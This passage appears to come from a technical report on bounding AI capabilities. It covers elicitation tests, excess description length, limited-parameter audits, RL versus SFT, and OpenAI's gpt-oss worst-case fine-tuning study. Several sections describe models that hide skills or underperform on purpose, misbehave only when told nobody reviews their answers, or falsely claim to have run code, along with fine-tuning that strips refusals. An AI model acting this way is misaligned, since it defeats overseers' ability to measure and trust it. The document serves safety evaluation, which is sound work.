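The speed of the rise is more informative, but it also depends on the training recipe. If the learning rate is too low, a skill the model already has will emerge slowly, as if the model were learning it. A sudden rise doesn't prove the model already had the skill either. In the Pythia pretraining runs, the probability of a correct answer jumped within a short stretch of training even though the models were learning the skills for the first time.

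### Four practical tests

The easiest test to run is to train on very few examples. A few solved problems can't cover a whole subject, so if they raise the score on hundreds of different problems, the model probably had most of the skill already. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their loss on new examples fell.

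A few examples can still teach a great deal, which weakens this test. One worked solution may state a general method, and one coded message with its translation may teach a simple cipher. A failure is also ambiguous. The smaller Qwen models may have lacked the skill, or may have had some of it but been unable to use R1's long solutions.

Another test is to train the model on one subject and measure its score on another, since physics examples, for instance, don't contain the answers to biology questions. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models passed such a test across branches of mathematics. But training can also teach a habit that helps in every subject, such as checking each option before answering, which would raise the biology score without revealing hidden biology knowledge. A lack of transfer doesn't show that the skill is absent, either. Oak, the auditing-game model that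 underperformed only on hacking puzzles, barely improved on them when its auditors trained it on other tests.

The evaluator can also train the model on the answer format alone, for example by shuffling which answer goes with which question. The model can still learn to reply with a single letter, but not which letter is correct. If its score rises anyway, it could probably already work out the answers but was presenting them badly. If the score doesn't rise, this rules out only the format as the obstacle, and long training on shuffled answers may teach the model to guess. The test is harder to build for long answers, where format and content overlap. For example, a template for an experimental plan with headings for controls and likely faults already teaches some planning.

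An evaluator can give the same training to a comparison model believed to lack the skill. In a hypothetical example, the tested model's score rises from 20% to 55%, while the comparison model's rises from 20% to 30%. The training apparently teaches enough to add about 10 points, so most of the tested model's 35-point gain probably came from something it already had.

This inference assumes that the two models learn equally well from the same data. A smaller model is therefore a poor comparison, as the Qwen results suggest. The best comparison is a model of the same size and design pretrained without the subject, like the filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues, but few evaluators have one. The inference is also partly circular, because the belief that the comparison model lacks the skill is itself an upper bound. If that model has the skill too and hides it, both scores will rise,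 and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the training taught it.

### Counting the information that training supplies

A more general approach is to measure how much information the model takes from its training data. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) derive such a measure from a communication problem. Alice has a set of questions with their correct labels, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of the model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

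She can use the model's predictions to compress them. If the model gives the correct label a probability of one half, sending it costs 1 bit, and if the probability is one quarter, it costs 2 bits. In general, label $y_i$ for question $x_i$ costs

$$\ell_i=-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the prediction of the model after training on the first $i-1$ examples. This is the ordinary training loss, measured in bits before the model learns from that label. After each label, Alice and Bob both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical and later labels usually cost less. By the end, Bob has received $\sum \ell_i$ bits and can reproduce the trained model.

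Some of those bits describe details of individual labels that even the trained model can't predict. Its average loss on new questions, $L_{\text{test}}$, measures this remaining cost per label. Subtracting it for all $n$ labels leaves the excess description length (EDL):

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-nL_{\text{test}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, their losses before the model learns from them add up to 90 bits, and the final test loss is 0.3 bits. Then

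$$\text{EDL}=90-100\times0.3=60\text{ bits}.$$

The model has absorbed 60 bits that help it answer new questions. Suppose a second model's loss is 1 bit on each of the first five labels and 0.3 bits on each of the other 95. Its total is $5+28.5=33.5$ bits, so its EDL is only 3.5 bits. Both models finish with the same loss, but the first needed about 17 times as much information to reach it, so the second is more likely to have had the skill already.

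The sum includes only the first pass through the data, but later epochs still affect the EDL through the final test loss. If the labels are random, nothing the model learns helps with new questions, and the expected EDL is zero. A clearly negative EDL indicates that training made the model worse at predicting new labels, for example by overfitting.

### What happens as the dataset grows

A single EDL value is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues look at how the EDL per example changes with dataset size. If training reveals a skill, the first few examples contribute most of the EDL and each further example adds less, so the EDL per example falls. If training teaches a skill with many parts, the EDL per example can rise at first, because the model has to learn a large share of them before it does well on new questions.

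As a simplified example, suppose a model could interpret a task in eight equally likely ways, each giving a different answer to the first question. One labelled example identifies the right interpretation and supplies $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The model needs no more information after that, so the EDL averaged over $n$ examples is $3/n$ bits per example.

For teaching, suppose that a task has $K$ separate concepts, that examples draw on them at random, and that one example of a concept lowers the loss on all later questions about it by $\Delta$ bits. If there are $r=n/K$ examples per concept, the formula that Donoway and colleagues derive for the expected EDL per example comes to approximately

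$$\Delta\,\frac{1-e^{-r}-r e^{-r}}{r}.$$

With 100 concepts and $\Delta=1$ bit, the two cases compare as follows.

| Training examples | EDL per example, revealed skill (bits) | EDL per example, taught skill (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 179 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The figure for the taught skill peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept and then falls, because new examples mostly repeat concepts the model has already learned. The experiment therefore has to start with very small datasets, since an evaluator whose smallest dataset had 200 examples would see a falling curve in both cases and could mistake a taught skill for a revealed one.

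Learning the answer format can cause the same mistake when the training set is small. A model usually picks up the format from a few examples, so EDL per example falls before the model has begun to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the answer tokens, or normalising the format first.

EDL also depends on the training recipe. If a lower learning rate kept the second model at 1 bit per label for 50 examples instead of five, its EDL would be 35 bits instead of 3.5, even though it knew the same things before training. Evaluators should therefore tune the recipe first, then use it for every model they compare. EDL also varies with the choice and order of the examples, so evaluators should measure it over several runs.

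Even a well-measured EDL can be small when the model has learned something important. A rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of the test questions adds only about 0.02 bits per label, although those questions may be the dangerous ones. EDL also measures how well a model predicts labels, not how well it performs the task. The small Qwen models got better at predicting R1's solutions without getting better at solving problems. So far, the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

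### Experiments on revealing and teaching

Donoway and colleagues summarise a companion paper that tested these predictions on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The models were versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. EDL per token fell steadily with more data when training revealed a skill, and rose at first when it taught one. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped almost to zero.

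In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols, so they knew the model had it. They then trained the model on a task where the results had previously fit the pattern for teaching a new skill. This time the results fit the pattern for revealing an existing one, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

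*Bits That Count* (2026) uses EDL on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that a few bits from a single example can often bring a model to a large share of its best performance, while teaching a skill to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025), limited the number of trained parameters instead of the amount of data. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits, which is far too little to store a large body of technical knowledge. The model must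 therefore have had most of the relevant knowledge already, although some of the recovered gap may have come from learning the answer format.

These results support using EDL for skills that a model has but does not display by default. It is less clear that the pattern would hold for a skill hidden in a way that resists training. For example, a circuit-broken model might absorb a lot of information before its skill returned, and an evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the training had taught the skill.

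### Training a random fraction of the weights

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used the idea of restricting the weights to audit models for unwanted behaviours that appear only in unusual circumstances, such as ignoring risks when nobody reviews the answers. Any capable model could produce these behaviours, so the test looks for tendencies rather than missing skills.

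The auditor collects blatant examples of the behaviour and trains the model on them, usually for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. (For the larger models, these are the weights in the small LoRA matrices.) The auditor then repeats the run with all the trainable weights. If $e_p$ is the score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour after the restricted run, and $e_1$ is the score after the full run, the result is

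$$R_p=\frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

A behaviour the model already has should need a smaller change to bring out, so the ratio should be higher. Some behaviours are easy for any model to learn, so a high ratio alone is weak evidence that the model already had the behaviour. The auditor therefore also runs the test on control models believed to lack the behaviour, or trains the same model on control behaviours it is believed to lack.

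In the first experiment, Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when it was told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers. The other, the control, always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks did not reveal a difference between them. The researchers then trained 5% of the weights on 450 examples, and the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs.

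The method also worked on seven models built by another team from Qwen3-14B, using 200 examples of related behaviours instead of the hidden behaviours. The separation was clearest when 10–20% of the adapter's weights were trained. The sample was favourable because Kane and colleagues had selected models that already showed their behaviour clearly under other tests. Ten per cent of a rank-16 adapter on a model this size is several million weights, easily enough to teach a new behaviour, so the evidence comes from the comparison with the control, not from how few weights were trained.

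Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained. Gemma3-27b-it sometimes writes as if it were distressed after several turns of conversation. With 15–25% of the weights, it recovered the level of apparent distress it reached with full training, while control models from two other families did not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With 5% of the weights, its ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An extensive prompt search had found ways to trigger the false claims about running code, but neither of the control behaviours.

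The method can fail if the wrong fraction of the weights is trained. With too few, the model learns nothing, and with all of them the difference from the controls disappears. The useful fraction was 3–10% for most of the built-in behaviours but 10–50% for laziness, which means doing only part of a task. When Kane and colleagues trained each of the five models on all five behaviours with 5% of the weights, none learned laziness well, including the model that had it built in. For Gemma's apparent distress, 5% was enough in one comparison, but another gave 15–25%. An auditor who tries many fractions and reports the one with the largest difference may find a hidden behaviour that isn't there, so it would be safer to choose the fraction beforehand using known cases.

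Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also needs examples of the behaviour and does not identify the circumstances that trigger it.

An evaluator who adapts the method to capabilities should also subtract the starting score from both numbers in the ratio. Otherwise, if a model scores 25% on multiple-choice questions by guessing and 50% after full training, a restricted run that teaches it nothing gets a ratio of 0.5 instead of zero. Even with this correction, nobody has shown that the method can distinguish a hidden skill from an absent one.

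### Whether RL adds abilities or makes existing answers likelier

RL programs have discovered strategies in games that no person showed them, so RL can teach new skills even though it provides no answers to copy. If RL also teaches language models new skills, a high score after RL could overstate what prompting would have achieved with the original model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems as $k$ grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model allowed 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems before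 RL than after.

The researchers conclude that RL mostly made correct answers more likely on problems the original model could already sometimes solve, and made some rare solutions harder to find. As evidence, they report that the original models assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

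A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer by luck. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the original model had one for 5 of 6, and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a random guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

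This is good evidence about the recipes they tested, on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't show that RL can never add an ability, and they suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might. A high score after ordinary RL is more likely to reflect a skill the model already had than one it learned in training. The RL-trained model may also fail at problems the original can solve when given many attempts, so an evaluator needs to test both models.

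Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reply that RL can go further if it gets help with problems the model never solves. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. In each of three rounds, they took 10 problems the model rarely solved and 10 it never solved, briefly trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20, and then ran ordinary RL on a wider set of problems chosen for difficulty.

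They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points, consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. The improvement came from the teacher's solutions and RL together, so it is not evidence that RL adds abilities without outside help.

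It is also debatable whether the training added an ability. The teacher supplied solutions to only 20 problems per round, and by the few-examples test, a large gain from so little data suggests the model already had the skill. It could have had the skill and still failed 256 times, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 97% chance of failing all 256.

Cai and colleagues also cite studies with more optimistic conclusions about RL, including some that score the reasoning as well as the final answer and one that used longer, carefully controlled training. Adding easier puzzles let ordinary RL succeed on the branching puzzle, although no one showed the model a solution. This is stronger evidence that RL can work without a teacher, but a result on an artificial puzzle may not hold for dangerous real-world tasks.

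### What the original model could reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* proposes asking which behaviours a model can reach in practice, given limits on sampling, search and training, instead of whether RL or SFT adds abilities. It calls this set of behaviours the model's accessible support. Training that makes behaviours within the set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. Both SFT and RL can do either, depending on where SFT's examples or RL's attempts come from.

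The argument starts from the fact that many RL recipes penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Let $p_0(y)$ be the original probability of answer $y$, $R(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a new probability $q(y)$ proportional to $p_0(y)e^{R(y)/\beta}$. For two answers $a$ and $b$, this means

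$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model has two possible answers, and the wrong one is 1,000 times more likely. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training would raise the chance of the correct answer from 0.1% to about 13% with $\beta=0.2$, or to about 96% with $\beta=0.1$. A large jump in accuracy can therefore come entirely from making an answer more frequent when the original model already gave it once in a thousand attempts.

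The paper distinguishes such rare answers from behaviours behind a barrier, which a model can reach only by getting through a series of unlikely steps, as in a long proof or a task with many tool calls. Ordinary sampling almost never completes the series. Rewards for useful steps, information from tools, or search that retains promising partial solutions can make success reachable. According to the paper, RL combined with these methods can create a capability.

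On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly observed RL making rare answers more common, while Cai and colleagues added outside information that may have helped the model past a barrier. This fits both sets of results, but the paper has no experiments of its own and offers no single way to measure which behaviours are accessible. Accessibility also depends on how many attempts someone can make. A success rate of one in 10,000 is out of practical reach with 256 attempts, but within reach with 100,000.

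That dependence is less of a problem for an upper bound, because the claim already has to state which users it covers and what resources they have. Suppose a trained model solves 40% of a set of programming tasks in one attempt, and the original model solves 45% in 256 attempts, including nearly all the same tasks. A user who can run the programs and make 256 attempts could already solve nearly all of those tasks with the original model, so the evaluator should include the skill in the bound even for users who can only prompt. If the original model solves only 10% in 256 attempts, the training may have taught the rest or made very rare successes common. The evaluator can then try more attempts and better prompts on the original model, and should keep 40% as the cautious estimate until the results settle the question.

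## How developers use these bounds in release decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether the best score its testers reached, plus an allowance for what they missed, stays below a level it considers dangerous. The main published example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, two open-weight models released in August 2025. OpenAI had to make this judgement in advance because it can't add safeguards to the models or withdraw them once others hold the weights. Eric Wallace, who led the study with Olivia Watkins, said the aim was to "estimate a rough 'upper bound' on the possible harms from adversaries", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

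Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that a determined attacker would train the model further and use that version instead. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity.

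### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The study assumes an attacker who knows machine learning, has good RL software, can collect data in the dangerous field and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The permitted set $S$ therefore includes extensive further training but not building a new model.

The boundary is less firm than it sounds. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker mainly lacks the expertise, the data and the money for failed experiments.

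METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, notes that the assumptions did not cover a biology start-up retraining the model heavily for its own purposes and publishing the new weights. An attacker with little money could then build on those weights and benefit from the start-up's spending. Since people often share modified versions of open-weight models, this seems a real gap in $S$.

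OpenAI tracks a third kind of risk, AI self-improvement, but did not fine-tune gpt-oss for it. Wallace and colleagues considered the model far from the threshold and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. They based this conclusion on tests of the released model and of a version trained not to refuse.

### What the extra training achieved

The team first used RL to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability, as measured by GPQA. They then trained one version on biology material and web browsing, and another on hacking puzzles with a command line.

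OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Human comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% for experts | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers | One point above o3, below the experts |
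| ProtocolQA: correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% for experts | Below o3 and the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same for unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below o3 and the expert |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | Slightly above the original model, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | None | Zero without hints, like every other model tested |

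The released model scored zero on the long biology questions because it refused to answer them. From a test of that version, OpenAI would have learned almost nothing about what an attacker could get from the weights.

The training helped much less in cybersecurity. The original model never refused on these tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. The browser was also little use. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

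Wallace and colleagues tried other methods on the hacking puzzles. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3, and had gpt-oss reword those solutions in case the other model's style was hard to imitate. They also built a scaffold in which the model proposed several next actions and chose the best. None of these methods added more than 4 percentage points.

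They also estimated what repeated attempts would add, by fitting this curve to the share of puzzles solved at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the success rate per attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for a model being likely to fail a puzzle again once it has failed it. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent, and with a smaller value each retry adds less to the chance of solving the puzzle. The fitted curve reaches a 75% solve rate on the professional puzzles at 367 attempts per puzzle.

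Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker may be able to make many attempts offline, for instance when searching public code for flaws, but that needing many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The estimate of 367 attempts is rough because it depends on extending the curve, but anyone who holds the weights can make that many for the price of the computing. OpenAI's main cybersecurity results allow only twelve attempts, so they are not an upper bound for offline work.

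### How good a bound it is

The argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, and that o3 is below High. The first claim is well supported. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with the RL software it uses for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. It didn't train on the professional puzzles, and it decided when to stop training by testing on a separate set, Cybench. In biology, it added training material on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model's weakest area, and the model still did worse than the experts.

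SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, supplied four further biology tests. On these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a competing open-weight model, with a browser. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual probing, found the fine-tuned model less reliable and less thorough than o3. "No better than o3" is a fair summary, but "below o3" is slightly too strong for biology.

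The second step is harder to check. METR reports that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model that did somewhat better than o3 on ProtocolQA and matched it on the others might have counted as High. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added for this study, compares models with experts on 52 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 6 points. The month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The threshold was probably not far above what OpenAI's best models could do.

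It is also unclear how thoroughly the team searched. Wallace and colleagues describe a single RL run for biology and don't say how many seeds they used for either field. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test results, so they leave out variation between training runs. For the training to reduce refusals, they mention "mild hyperparameter tuning", and according to the model card, the team also checked its settings with colleagues and changed them where necessary. Neither document gives the range of learning rates tried or the result of a run with twice the budget. OpenAI may well have done more than it published, and its engineers had trained many models with the same software, but an outsider can't tell whether a second run would have scored 5 points higher.

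Another weakness of the cybersecurity result is that a better scaffold might fix some of the model's failures. Wallace and colleagues found that the model misjudged time limits, gave up too soon on promising approaches, and guessed. They call these failures of general agentic ability and say it is unsurprising that training on hacking puzzles did not fix them. But some, such as giving up with most of the budget unused, look like failures that would count as spurious under METR's elicitation guidelines. Wallace and colleagues concede that their scaffolds were simple and that several other studies have done better with scaffolds that track progress and delegate tasks to other agents.

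OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation, and the model never succeeded on the simulated networks. Thirty failures in a row on one network are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, someone with twelve attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The model also had difficulty with simpler tasks, which is stronger evidence that its capability is limited.

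OpenAI says in the model card that its results on hacking puzzles "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. The card also says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold even with robust fine-tuning. Both statements can be true if the threshold is far enough above the scores, but OpenAI gives no figure for that gap.

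### The comparison with rival open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add to the danger already posed by open-weight models. It compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most biology tests at least one of them scored close to it.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so the study sets no upper bound on what those models can do. If anything, the comparison overstates how much risk gpt-oss adds, since the same training would probably have raised the rivals' scores.

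The greater difficulty is that the question compares each model only with the last one released. Even if every developer shows that its model is only slightly better, a series of small steps can carry open-weight models past a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

### What outside reviewers could change

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method while OpenAI could still change it. They saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent.

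Some of the changes made the bound stronger. METR asked OpenAI to use training data closer to ProtocolQA and to separate refusals from real failures, and OpenAI did both. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models.

OpenAI declined an urgent request to let models generate several attempts and pick the best on all its evaluations, because it expected little gain. Of the three urgent requests it turned down, this one is the most relevant to an upper bound. The scaffold it tested on hacking puzzles had added little, but such methods may still help on other kinds of tasks.

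The review's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and submitted its account to OpenAI for approval. It says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to a confidential draft.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold, and it asked which expert baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. It later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. A reviewer who doesn't know the threshold $U$ can judge whether the search was good, but not whether its result was low enough.

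Developers have some reason to use judgement here, since no single benchmark measures how much a model would help a novice. METR accepts that new tests make fixed thresholds awkward. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before the evaluation begins.

### Using the result again

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the two models fine-tuned to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI had added no biology or cybersecurity data, so it decided that the earlier worst-case estimate also applied to the new models.

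Reusing the old model's bound for a fine-tuned version is reasonable if the original attacker could have done the same fine-tuning. Suppose the training costs $c$ and the attacker has a budget of $b$. Starting from the new model, the attacker can reach at most what they could have reached from the old one with a budget of $b+c$. The old bound therefore still applies if it had enough margin to cover the extra $c$, which is probably small compared with a seven-figure budget. Any weakness in the original search also affects the reused bound.

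In later experiments by Ryd and colleagues on gpt-oss-120b, SFT followed by RL recovered hidden skills that RL alone almost always missed, which is a reason to try more than RL. OpenAI's biology model relied on RL, and the team reports trying SFT only for cybersecurity. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss was hiding biology knowledge, and before the specialised training it already answered many of the questions well. But on problems it almost never solved, a few good demonstrations might have produced some successes for RL to reinforce.

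### When the weights stay private

A developer that keeps the weights secure needs a bound only on what people can do through its service. If it can't establish one, it can treat the model as highly capable and release it with safeguards, as OpenAI did when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High. OpenAI was similarly uncertain in 2026, when it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. If a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can train many such safeguards away.

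Access to a model's private weights does not make a weak test stronger. Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so they had the weakness that Greenblatt and colleagues identified. As a hypothetical example, suppose the earlier model scored 30% on a task and Claude 3 scored 35% after training on its demonstrations. Claude 3's limit might be 35%, or the weak demonstrations might have held its score down from a limit of 60%.

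Anthropic could have narrowed the range by comparing the result with Claude 3's best prompted score, by training on the model's own best answers, or by using RL where it had a reliable grader. OpenAI's cybersecurity study avoided the most serious part of the problem because its demonstrations came from a precursor of o3 and included only successful solutions.

OpenAI and Anthropic also test "helpful-only" versions of their closed models, which have refusals removed. In the auditing game, removing refusals did not bring back the hidden skills, so a low score from such a version is not enough to set an upper bound without training on the dangerous task.

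### Requirements that a weak test could meet

OpenAI's framework and the EU's code of practice both call for a serious effort to elicit a model's capabilities, but a developer could satisfy much of their wording with a test that would miss a skill the model has. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code.

| Requirement | Weak test that might pass | What would make a failure informative |
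|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: test a version with a negligible refusal rate | A model that complies with every request but still underperforms | Training on the task, with a control that recovers a hidden skill |
| OpenAI: use the best available scaffolds | A good scaffold with a small token budget | A budget at least as large as the users could afford |
| OpenAI: fine-tune a model whose weights it will release | One run at one learning rate | A search over settings, several seeds and a doubled run |
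| EU code: match the abilities of potential misusers | A search sized for an unrealistically poor attacker | A stated budget and skill level, with allowance for work that others publish |
| EU code: minimise under-elicitation | A careful search with no estimate of what it missed | A margin based on how much extra effort still adds |

The last of these requirements is stricter about poor tests than the table may suggest. A developer that ran one badly tuned experiment when it could easily have run ten has not minimised under-elicitation. But a regulator would need the training logs to find this out, because a badly tuned run and a thorough one can produce the same low score.

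Neither text, as summarised here, sets a minimum number of runs or a size for the safety margin. A fixed number of runs would be hard to choose, since three seeds may be enough for a stable recipe but far too few for one that works one time in five. A rule could instead require the developer to show that its procedure recovers a known skill, and to keep searching until further effort is unlikely to bring the model to the threshold. That would take more work on some models than on others, and it might not fit into the 14 business days that OpenAI allowed for its reviewers' suggestions.

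## Writing an honest report of a bound

A report on an upper bound has to show readers how thorough the search was, and evaluators should draft it before they test the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts drafting the report early as part of preregistration, along with approving the experiments in advance. An early draft also commits evaluators to the ceiling $U$, the users and the budget.

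### A template

| Entry | What to write | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and users | The task, the ceiling $U$, and the skill, access and budget of the people the claim covers | Whether the search covered what those people could do |
| 2. Model and access | The exact version, how it differs from the released one, the active safeguards, and whether the evaluators could train it | Whether the result applies to the released model |
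| 3. Prompts and scaffolds | Every one tried, with its score, token budget and number of attempts | Whether a better prompt or a larger budget was within easy reach |
| 4. Training | The source and number of demonstrations, the grader, the method and the compute | Whether weak demonstrations or missing rewards held the score down |
| 5. Settings | Every learning rate, run length, LoRA rank and template tried | Whether the best setting lies inside the range |
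| 6. Seeds | The score of every run, including runs that crashed, failed or stopped early | How often the recipe works |
| 7. Positive controls | The known skill, how much of it the recipe recovered, and in how many runs | Whether the recipe could have found a skill |
| 8. Held-out scores | The best prompted and best trained scores on fresh items, with intervals | How precise the lower bound is |
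| 9. Methods not tried | Each method open to the users but missing from the search, with the reason | Where a higher score might come from |
| 10. Safety margin | The number and the past cases behind it, or a statement that there is none | Whether the allowance has any evidence behind it |
| 11. Retest | The date on which the claim lapses, and the events that end it sooner | Whether the claim still holds today |

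Evaluators have to fill in the entries on prompts, settings and seeds as they go, because few people can reconstruct a month of abandoned experiments afterwards. The network (NAAIMES) asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score, as well as the settings they discarded. The entry on the model should name the company or software that ran it, because providers can serve the same weights with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, and a weakened copy will score too low.

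The held-out set needs enough items to give a narrow confidence interval. NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a 200-item benchmark, holding out a quarter leaves about 50 items for the final score. If a model gets 36% of those right, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 49%, which is too wide for most ceilings. The evaluator should work out how narrow the interval has to be and choose the split to match.

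The report should also explain which kinds of variation the interval includes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. An interval for one trained model doesn't include the variation between runs, so the report has to list the scores from all the seeds beside it.

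### What STREAM and the official guides ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria. A developer's report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

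To partly meet the elicitation criterion, a report must list the methods used in each test, including the prompts, sampling strategy, tools and scaffolds. Full credit also requires details of the fine-tuning dataset, how the evaluators designed the prompts, the limits on time or tokens, and the sampling settings. Other criteria cover which model version the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, how hard the evaluators tried to get round them, and how many times they ran the test.

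A model can score higher with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did so on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed refusals had damaged the model. A report on an upper bound should therefore give both scores.

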